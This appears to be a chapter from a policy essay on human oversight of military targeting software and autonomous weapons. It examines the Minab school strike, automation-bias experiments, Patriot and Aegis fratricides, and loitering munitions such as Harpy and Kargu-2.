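On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 deaths. Keaten (2026) reports in *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* that the mission called the school "clearly identifiable" and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The Trump administration has not directly accepted blame.

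O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not released its investigation by late November 2026. No official finding on the causes is therefore public, and the known details come from people who spoke to journalists.

The accounts agree most about the outdated data. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* cites a person familiar with the preliminary finding, who said that Central Command had used coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school's land had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Air Force Times notes that, in satellite images, a wall appeared between the two between 2013 and 2016. According to Bloomberg's account of the inquiry, summarised in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), some American analysts saw the changes, but the main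 targeting database still listed a military site. A *Los Angeles Times* report, relayed by The Decoder, adds that the military missed an analyst's note and that its systems didn't exchange data.

People then left the old entry uncorrected. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", and that this directly contributed to the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were part of the Pentagon's targeting platform. Bloomberg's sources said that no civilian-harm specialists assessed the site and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

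In the spring, Just Security noted that officials thought AI was unlikely to have caused the strike on the school, and Semafor's sources blamed people. But by September, Bloomberg was reporting that Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

These accounts can all be true. The wrong classification was in the database before Maven used it, so better image recognition in Maven would not have helped unless somebody had compared a recent image with the entry. Maven may still have moved the site up the list or left people less time to look at it. Bloomberg's sources said work on the proposed target list took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Nobody has established whether the military would have attacked the school without Maven.

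As with the embassy in Belgrade, several steps relied on one outdated entry, but here the evidence of the mistake was much easier to find. The images showed a playground, sports markings and separate entrances, and the school had its own website. An officer who looked would have had a good chance of noticing the mistake.

### Fast and deliberate judgment

Sharkey's distinction between fast and deliberate judgment helps to explain why an officer might not look for evidence that a proposed target is wrong. Deliberate judgment takes effort and can include that search. For example, an officer reviewing a name on a list might ask who has used the phone in the past month, but finding out requires a query to another system and perhaps a call to a colleague. In twenty seconds, the officer has time only for fast judgment, which relies on whatever is already on the screen.

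Workload has a similar effect even when nobody sets a time limit. If nine nominations in ten are right, an officer who approves every one is right nine times in ten, and after a few hundred names approving becomes a habit. The officer seldom learns which strikes hit the wrong person, so feedback rarely breaks the habit. A reviewer who gets 14 minutes for each target may spend 13 of them on the first doubtful case and then hurry through the rest.

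The display matters because people making fast judgments tend to ignore missing evidence. A marker that reads "military facility" gives a reviewer no reason for doubt, but if it adds "last checked 2013", even a hurried reviewer may notice that the evidence is old. A score of 0.9 hides such gaps because it sums up the evidence in favour and leaves out what nobody examined. Sharkey's objection to a single recommendation with an "approve" button is partly to this kind of screen, and a better screen would meet some of it. But a better screen won't help if the officer has no time to investigate the doubts it raises.

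### Experiments on automation bias

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, one in a laboratory and one online, that tested whether people would follow worthless advice. More than 500 people took part, each controlling a simulated armed drone. They saw eight pictures of possible targets, each for less than a second and each with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which it was. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire.

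When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answers about two-thirds of the time. Their first answers were right in about 70 per cent of cases and their final ones in about 50 per cent, no better than chance. Making the robot look more human had only a modest effect. The researchers had shown participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of drone-strike damage, and had urged them to treat the task as real.

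Participants committed to an answer before they heard the robot's, which is the remedy for automation bias mentioned earlier, but most still deferred to the robot. The remedy probably works better when people have stronger evidence than a picture they saw for half a second. Holbrook and colleagues deliberately made the task hard and never told participants whether they were right, so nobody could learn that the robot was useless.

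In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied who is most likely to follow a machine's advice. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and could change their answers after advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. The experimenters also varied how competent they said the adviser was.

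In one survey, people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. People also used the advice differently when the task was harder or the adviser was described as more competent. This evidence suggests that a one-day course on an army's new software could move officers from distrust to excessive trust. However, the survey compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through training.

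Neither experiment used people who approve targets for a living. The closest good evidence on trained staff comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Scans rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
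|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience more than doubled the share of bad suggestions that the radiologists overcame, but even the most experienced group erred on more than half of them. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), an older review, likewise found automation bias in both novices and experts, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

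These percentages should not be used to calculate error rates for a real strike cell. An officer there may have a second sensor, a lawyer and a colleague who knows the town. The drone experiment offered none of these. The officer also works longer shifts than any volunteer, under pressure from commanders who want targets. The extra help should reduce errors, while the long shifts and pressure should increase them, and the published experiments don't show which effect is larger. People also don't always defer to software. The chatbot users in Kong and colleagues' data gave its advice too little weight. Still, in a real strike cell too, an expert's approval of a wrong nomination is probably weak evidence that the expert checked it.

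### Software as a check on people

Militaries also hit the wrong people when no software has proposed the targets. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups Minab with the attacks on the Kunduz hospital and on the car in Kabul. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". A program can compare every target on a list with records of schools and hospitals, however long the list and whatever the hour. It can also flag a building that has changed since the last inspection.

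Some evidence suggests that this can work. Maven marked the shepherd in less than a second, while the analyst had needed 40 seconds. At Minab, if CNN's sources are right, the software correctly flagged the intelligence as old, and people overrode the warning. Better software might also fix the failures that the *Los Angeles Times* described, a missed note and systems that didn't exchange data. These are only a handful of cases, and no army has published a count of the wrong strikes that its software prevented, but they show that the software isn't always less reliable than the person approving its targets.

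Another argument for such software is that it could make targeting both faster and more careful. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. On those figures, 100 minutes of work on a target included three minutes of analysis. If software did all the gathering, the same staff could handle ten times as many targets and spend 10 minutes analysing each one. CSIS makes the weaker claim that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgment, but gives no error rates to support it.

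But armies can use the savings to cut staff instead. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a famous targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Three per cent of 2,000 people's time equals 60 people analysing full-time, three times the new cell's entire staff, though this comparison is rough because the 3 per cent and the 2,000 come from different sources. A smaller cell also has fewer people who might know the street, like the officer who remembered where the agency's headquarters in Belgrade really was.

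Warnings also have a precision, the share that point to a real mistake. Suppose 400 of 1,000 targets have records old enough to set off an alert, and four of those 400 sites have since become civilian. The precision is then only 1 per cent, and hurried officers will soon learn to dismiss the alerts. An alert that appeared only when a recent image differed from the record would be much rarer and harder to ignore. CNN's sources said that officials bypassed the warnings before Minab, but did not say how many other targets carried the same warning that day.

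## Defensive systems that fire unless a person stops them

Somebody could have corrected the outdated entry for the school at Minab in the years before the strike, but a ship's crew that detects an incoming missile may have less than a minute to respond. If approval to fire comes too late, the crew may die. Navies and armies therefore defend ships and bases with operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which fire without waiting for approval.

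### How many seconds a missile leaves

A missile that skims the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is close. A radar can first detect it at about 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height) kilometres, with both heights in metres. For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile flying at 5 metres, that is about 28 kilometres.

Suppose the defending system needs 10 seconds to work out the missile's course. Its interceptor averages 600 metres a second and has to hit the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship. The table shows the time left after these delays for a missile flying just below the speed of sound and for one flying between two and three times as fast as sound.

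| | Missile at 300 metres a second | Missile at 900 metres a second |
|---|---|---|
| Flight from the radar's horizon to the ship | 93 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Working out the missile's course | −10 | −10 |
| Interceptor's flight to 5 kilometres | −8 | −8 |
| Missile's last 5 kilometres | −17 | −6 |
| Left for a decision | 58 seconds | 7 seconds |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the time to decide to about an eighth, because some delays stay the same. A crew that wants time for a second shot has even less time to decide. If the first interception has to happen 10 kilometres out, the crew has 33 seconds to decide when facing the slower missile and no time when facing the faster one.

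The best way to gain time is to detect missiles from further away. A radar aircraft at 7,000 metres has a horizon of about 350 kilometres for the same missile. If its radar can pick out the missile at that distance, the ship has nearly 20 minutes' warning of the slower missile.

Guns and short-range missiles, the last line of defence, have the least time to respond. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems. Several of the short-range ones reportedly take around six seconds to go from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode.

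### What the operator does in each mode

Patriot is a ground-based system that the US Army uses against aircraft and missiles. Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and weapons into one combat system. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects ships, and sometimes bases, at very short range. All three can wait for a person's approval or fire without it.

| System | The operator's part when approval is required | The operator's part in automatic mode |
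|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Checks how the software has classified an object and authorises each engagement | Watches, and can halt an engagement or abort a missile in flight |
| Aegis | Decides which tracked objects to engage and orders each shot | Sets rules beforehand for what the system may engage, then watches and can stop it |
| Phalanx | Authorises fire at an object that the gun is tracking | Switches the gun on within set limits, then watches and can stop it |

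Armies and navies choose between these modes by policy as well as by need. In 2014 Lord Astor of Hever, answering for the British defence ministry, told Parliament that a person had to authorise weapons release even with Phalanx, which finds its own targets. He did not specify whether that meant approving each burst or only switching the gun to automatic.

Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where no friendly aircraft fly. Patriot covers the much busier airspace below. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Hawley describes this history in *Patriot Wars* (2017), drawing on more than 35 years of work on the system, most recently as an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory.

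That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. A ballistic missile engagement is too fast and complicated for a person to manage each step. But the automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, and Hawley says it gives operators few chances to influence the system's choices.

### The British Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry.

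Patriot's software classified objects by flight path and other features. One class was anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The criteria for this class were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not only those Iraq was known to have. When the Tornado began descending towards Ali Al Salem air base, it met the criteria, and the Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

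The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground staff had checked its encrypted mode before engine start, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any query during the mission. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, though a complete power failure would have disabled both modes.

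The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it covered generic threats but not Iraq's missiles or false alarms. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about other traffic in the area. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery lacked full links to headquarters, not that it fired by itself. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

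Bode and Watts write that the United States used Patriot in automatic mode in both Gulf wars, but Scharre writes that a person had to approve each engagement and approved the one against the Tornado. The inquiry's summary supports Scharre, since it describes a crew who decided to fire and launched the missile. The Tornado was therefore a target that the software proposed and a person wrongly approved.

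The broken transponder weakened all three of the safeguards that failed: the software's classification, IFF and the operator. They were therefore less independent than Scharre describes. The software used the missing IFF reply as one of the features for classifying an object as a missile, and the crew then relied on the same missing reply as their main further check. Because radio links were poor, they had little other evidence.

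US Central Command's investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under the existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British recommendations dealt mostly with the aircraft and its route planning. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry wanted an IFF check between every aircraft and a control authority after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The inquiry also recommended closer airspace coordination, because the procedures for returning aircraft did not account for the Patriot batteries' positions.

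### The American F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. They left Patriot batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the software could select a target but not fire at it.

On 2 April a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. According to Hawley, the tactical director, who coordinated the batteries from battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the order allowed them to fire. Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

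Hawley thinks that the interceptor's seeker looked for the ballistic missile, found none and locked onto the jet. Scharre says that Army investigators never established why the interceptor hit the jet. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, describes the incident as a firing at an aircraft that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. Better classification of aircraft would remedy the problem if the panel's description is right, but would do little about a false track caused by interference.

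In all of these accounts, software selected the target. The people involved had kept a way to prevent a launch but gave it up without realising it.

The inquiries nevertheless focused on people. Central Command's investigation, released after more than 20 months, attributed the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it judged that there was enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight. The operators could have aborted only if they doubted a track they had been trained to trust.

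The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's "largely automatic" procedure would be needed against heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also recommended better data sharing between air defences, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and fixing the encrypted IFF mode, which had already performed poorly in many exercises.

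Meanwhile, the US Air Force had barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. Patriot batteries had no more ballistic missiles to shoot at in that war, so nobody found out how much harm the restriction would have done.

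### Two wrong engagements out of eleven

Patriot made 11 engagements in the 2003 war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft, a rate that Army investigators called "unacceptable".

Eleven engagements are too few to establish how often Patriot would hit the wrong target in the long run. With two wrong engagements out of 11, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2 to 52 per cent. If the true rate were 3 per cent, a set of 11 would still include two or more wrong engagements about once in 24 times, and if it were 50 per cent, a set would include two or fewer about once in 31 times.

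Even that range does not account for the effect of one engagement on the next. Commanders changed their procedure because of the Tornado, and the new procedure contributed to the loss of the F/A-18.

The percentage of wrong engagements also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles instead of nine, and Patriot had engaged them all and still hit the same two aircraft, only 2 per cent of its engagements would have been wrong, though the system would have been just as dangerous to friendly pilots.

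A rate per flight is more useful for those pilots. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. The Defense Science Board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot batteries in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. But even software that misclassified one sortie in 1,000 would have shown its operators 41 false alarms alongside the nine real missiles.

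### When a captain decides to fire

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and sent warnings, which it did not answer. The captain decided to fire four minutes after the aircraft first appeared on radar.

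The crew told the captain that the aircraft was descending, but Aegis showed it climbing. A person selected this target even though the data was largely correct. Bode and Watts quote the Pentagon's investigation, which found that Aegis had "performed as designed" and that identifying the type of aircraft required human judgment.

Aegis did add to the confusion by automatically changing the airliner's track number, apparently without the captain's knowledge. The old number had passed to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier, so anyone who looked it up could have read the height of an aircraft that really was descending. The Navy later spent seven years researching such problems and redesigned parts of the display.

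The frigate USS Sides received the same radar data, but its captain correctly decided not to fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a combat aircraft. Specialists on the Sides recognised the aircraft's civilian transponder code at almost the same moment the Vincennes launched its missiles.

The Vincennes's captain also had a recent example of the opposite error. In May 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark watched an Iraqi jet for an hour without engaging it, and the jet then fired two missiles that killed 37 of them. The Navy responded by loosening its rules for opening fire, which made crews less likely to fail to engage a real threat but more likely to fire on the wrong target.

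In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile destroyed it. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

Houthi forces in Yemen had launched drones and cruise missiles at the American ships that night, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the first jet for a cruise missile. As TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports, the Navy's investigation held the captain responsible for the decision to shoot. People selected the targets, as in 1988, but this time much of their equipment was not working properly:

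- IFF had failed repeatedly, and the crew on watch did not know that it was out of order.
- The data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft had gone down for about three hours earlier that evening.
- The ship had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, until shortly before it fired.
- The radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own radar.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the crew also believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and that somebody had tagged the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. Somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The two launches were about a minute apart, but the crew didn't use that time to correct the mistake.

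The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including an IFF software problem that affected ships across the fleet, and has begun 15 training initiatives. The investigation judged that, even with the faults, the captain had enough information to know that firing was wrong.

### Who selected the target

In July 2014, a Buk missile launcher shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine. The launcher was apparently working without the separate radar and command vehicles of a normal battery, so its crew probably had little information about what they were firing at. It is uncertain how much of the engagement was automatic.

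In January 2020 an Iranian crew operating a Tor-M1 missile system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran. An Iranian commander said the operator had mistaken the plane for a cruise missile, had about ten seconds to decide and could not reach his superiors. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because the software would not have confused an airliner with a cruise missile, which flies very differently.

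| Shootdown | Deaths | Who selected the target | Main known error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 (Aegis) | 290 | A person | The crew misread the aircraft's height and identity |
| Tornado, 2003 (Patriot) | 2 | Software proposed it and a person approved | The software's description of a missile was too broad, and IFF failed |
| F/A-18, 2003 (Patriot) | 1 | Software | A false missile track, and an order that unintentionally allowed firing |
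| Malaysia Airlines 17, 2014 (Buk) | 298 | Not established | The crew probably mistook it for a military aircraft |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 (Tor-M1) | 176 | Probably a person | The operator reportedly mistook it for a cruise missile |
| F/A-18, 2024 (Aegis) | 0 | A person | The crew misidentified the jet while IFF and other equipment were faulty |

Software clearly selected the target by itself in only one of the six cases, which is a reason not to cite every wrong shot by an automated air defence as an error by an autonomous weapon. The table doesn't show that software is safer than people, because it lists well-known disasters and leaves out how often each mode was in use.

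### Why watching weakens attention and skill

After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, head of the Army's air-defence branch, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* adds that he worried about their "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation".

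The figures from that war support his point. Sixty batteries on watch around the clock for 30 days add up to 43,200 hours. If only one battery had to deal with each of the nine ballistic missiles, a battery would face a real target on average once in 4,800 hours, or once in 600 eight-hour shifts.

People find it very hard to stay alert for rare events. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021) lists monotony, fatigue, boredom and long stable periods with few important decisions among the causes of complacency. Automation can also give an operator more to watch, because a complex system has more components to check. After a long run without errors, each check seems less necessary.

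Skill declines for a related reason. Operators who supervise software mostly watch a screen, so they get less practice at classifying aircraft than operators who do it by hand on every shift. When something unusual happens, supervisors take longer to notice it and then have to work out what the system has been doing before they step in. Hawley says simulators help only partly, because the extreme situations in which a crew most needs its skill are also the hardest to train for.

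The US Army added to the problem after 1991 by giving Patriot crews less training and using less experienced people. The officer who decided to fire at the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training, according to an account that Bode and Watts cite. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley warned about relying on the automatic mode. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever formal powers the crew has.

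The Army has since taught crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications, and has added cases like those of 2003 to their training. But by 2017 the courses were not much longer, and crews moved on before they became truly proficient. Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

Cowen and Williams propose keeping operators engaged by having them consent to actions rather than step in only when something looks wrong. They make an exception for cases where there is almost no time, which covers the faster missile in the calculation above. Their proposal is therefore least applicable where armed forces have the best reason to use automatic fire.

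### Has supervision become nominal?

Bode and Watts conclude that human control over air defences has become "meaningless" in some targeting decisions. The 28 systems they studied, which include Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx, are in use in at least 60 states. They found that successive upgrades gave more tasks to software and left operators with small but "impossibly complex" roles. Operators take little part in what the software is doing but have to recognize when it is wrong, often within seconds.

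Bode and Watts set three conditions for real control. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the system's choices instead of just trusting it. The crew that shot down the Tornado met none of these conditions well. Bode and Watts also argue that states have come to accept such weak supervision as normal without openly agreeing to it, and that this could lower the standard for other autonomous weapons.

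The six-second response times are good evidence for the conclusion about short-range systems in automatic mode, since nobody can investigate a doubtful track in that time. They are weaker evidence about air defence in general, because they measure how fast a system can act, and crews often have longer than that. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute, and the captain of the Vincennes had four. Those crews mainly lacked a correct understanding of the aircraft they were tracking. In the stopping formula, *d*, the chance of recognising the error, was a bigger problem for them than *w*, the chance of having time to act.

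The study's sources also limit what it can show. Bode and Watts acknowledge that much of their information comes from manufacturers, ministries and the press, and that a system with an automatic mode may seldom use it. Their detailed cases are all failures. Cases in which a crew correctly overruled its software are much less likely to become public, because they leave no wreckage to investigate.

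In 2003 Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. But nine missiles is a small sample, and a system that stopped only 72 per cent of missiles would still stop all nine about one time in 20.

Interceptions can be hard to count. According to official figures for the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot destroyed 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. A congressional report put the share below 9 per cent. Part of the difference arose because the official successes included every case in which a Patriot missile exploded close enough to a Scud, whether or not it destroyed the Scud.

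Even a perfect record of interceptions would not show that supervision is more than nominal, because when the software correctly identifies a missile and the operator does nothing, the interception succeeds whether the operator is alert or asleep. But the record does weaken the case for requiring a person's approval every time. Such a requirement could let ballistic missiles through while adding little protection if hardly anything else in the area looks like one. The case for requiring approval is stronger in a sky with more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

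The most useful human decision may therefore come before the engagement, when a commander chooses the mode and the criteria for firing. With far more than a minute to decide, someone could have narrowed the criteria Patriot used to identify anti-radiation missiles or taken the batteries out of automatic mode.

### What counter-drone defences change

Attack drones are pushing armed forces to field new defences quickly and at many more sites. Their speed is usually manageable. A drone flying at 50 metres a second takes 100 seconds to cover 5 kilometres, longer than the ship had against either missile. But if 20 arrive together, one operator has five seconds for each. Many slow drones can therefore create the same pressure for automatic fire as one fast missile.

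Drones are also harder to identify. A small one returns a weak radar echo that can resemble a bird's, and many carry no IFF transponder. Armies that fly thousands of their own drones can't treat every drone as hostile. Bode and Watts cite media reports that the Russian-made Pantsir-S1, which can engage targets automatically, struggled against small, slow drones in Libya. A lower threshold would catch more drones but cause more false alarms. Around an airfield, slow objects include light aircraft and helicopters with people on board.

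A second sensor can help the operator identify a target. The manufacturer Thales says that the infrared camera on its Crotale system lets an operator distinguish a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, which a radar display does not. This is a sales claim, but a camera provides evidence independent of the radar if the operator has time to look.

More sites also mean more opportunities for error. If 600 counter-drone sites each observed as much friendly traffic as each of the 60 Patriot batteries did in 2003, and made mistakes at the same rate, they would make 20 wrong engagements a month instead of two. Many of these would destroy friendly drones and kill nobody, which may make commanders more willing to accept automatic fire. They might then keep the same settings when crewed aircraft enter the area.

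Fielding a system quickly leaves less time to discover such problems. Hawley writes that the first users of an automated system should expect to spend time learning what it can and can't do, and a unit that receives its equipment just before deployment has to learn this in combat. Quick software updates can make up for some of the lost time by correcting faults, as the Navy did with Aegis, and by narrowing the description of a target once an army knows which drones its enemy flies. But they don't give crews practice in working with the aircraft around them.

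The Gettysburg's crew had to fight Houthi drones and cruise missiles while friendly aircraft were landing nearby. The attack came sooner than expected, so commanders reassigned strike jets to help shoot down the incoming weapons. This put more friendly jets in the air while the crew had to distinguish them from enemy missiles. Air Force Times reports that the reassignment surprised the ship's captain, who called his superiors to voice concern.

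## Weapons that choose targets without supervision

People have to exercise all their control over an unsupervised weapon before launch, because nobody can abort its attack afterward the way a Patriot crew can abort a missile when it doubts a track. They choose the target profile, the area the weapon may search, how long it may search and how many times it may attack. Within those limits, the weapon attacks anything that matches the profile.

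### What the limits can exclude

Because a target profile describes only a type of target, the user chooses neither the specific target nor the exact time and place of the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) made this point in a 2021 statement that Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case for law students.

A target profile can be very simple. The Mark 60 CAPTOR, an American Cold War mine, lay on the seabed with a torpedo and a passive sonar. It released the torpedo when it detected the sound of a submarine, but not that of a surface ship. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) uses such mines as a precedent. He argues that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them a mission and decide where and when to use them.

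This is a reasonable account of who is responsible for an attack, but it is less useful for judging how safe the attack is. Limits on what a weapon may attack can rule out some kinds of mistakes in advance, such as torpedoing a ferry, but they can't prevent mistakes among the permitted targets, such as torpedoing a friendly submarine.

Limits work best where everything in the search area is a lawful target. Deveraux cites a 2018 American paper for the UN that describes a hypothetical weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex, and compares it to artillery fired at the same ground. Elsewhere, the risk depends on what besides lawful targets in the area fits the target profile.

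Suppose four enemy rocket launchers are somewhere within 2 kilometres of a point, and one civilian lorry in the same circle also fits the weapon's target profile. If the weapon attacks the first match it finds, and is equally likely to find any of the five first, it has a 20 per cent chance of hitting the lorry. If the commander is less sure where the launchers are and doubles the radius, the area quadruples. With such lorries spread evenly, the circle now holds four of them but still only four launchers, so the chance of hitting a lorry rises to 50 per cent with the same software.

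A longer search increases the risk because the area changes. Suppose there are no lookalikes in the area at launch, but they drive in at random times, on average one every two hours. The chance that at least one has arrived is 8 per cent after ten minutes, 39 per cent after an hour and 99 per cent after nine hours. Friendly troops may also advance into the area, or enemy troops may surrender. A supervisor who learned of any of these changes could stop the weapon, but an unsupervised weapon continues to operate within its original limits even if they are no longer appropriate.

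In the 1990s the US Air Force and Army began work on the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small flying munition that would search for ground vehicles with a laser sensor. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon cancelled it. According to Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary whom Deveraux quotes, Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially if it searched a wider area or for longer.

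Capping the number of engagements limits how often one fault can repeat, but it doesn't make any single engagement more likely to be right.

### Harpy

Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition in Scharre's comparison, dates from the 1980s and searches only for the emissions of air-defence radars. It can search for up to nine hours, according to an article in *The Verge* that Rešlová reprints. It needs a long search time because radar crews often switch off their sets to keep the emissions from revealing their location, and the Harpy has to outwait them.

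Few things in an ordinary town match this profile. The drone-weapons analyst Zachary Kallenborn told *The Verge* that a child walking down the street won't have a high-powered radar in their backpack. The Harpy is more likely to attack a friendly radar by mistake. If both sides use the same model, the Harpy can't distinguish them by their pulses, and a friendly battery has time to move in and switch on during a search that lasts several hours. The profile also doesn't include the radar's surroundings, so if an enemy crew parks its radar beside a block of flats after the launch, the Harpy may kill residents even though it attacks the intended target.

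There is no public figure for how often the Harpy attacks the wrong target, in tests or in combat. Confidence in the weapon therefore rests on how distinctive military radar signals are.

### Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous claim that a machine has attacked people on its own concerns the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter from the Turkish company STM. In late March 2020, forces of Libya's Tripoli government launched an offensive against Khalifa Haftar's troops. A UN panel of experts reported a year later that armed drones or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The panel described the autonomous weapons as "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

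The panel's wording does not establish that an autonomous robot killed anyone, although headlines reported the first such killing. The word "or" leaves open which weapon attacked whom. A drone that doesn't *require* a link may still have had one, with an operator choosing the target. The panel attributes no death to a Kargu-2. Its phrase "significant casualties" refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, although *The Verge* applied it to his forces in general. Jack McDonald, who lectures on war at King's College London, pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were also used in the fighting, which makes it even harder to trace a casualty to one weapon.

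STM denied the account. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator has to press a button to attack and can cancel until the drone strikes, according to the EurAsian Times. He said the drone used autonomy only to navigate and to tell people, animals and vehicles apart. STM's product page, *KARGU*, also states that the operator performs the whole strike. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied autonomous attacks but conceded that "technologically, we can put this capability on the field".

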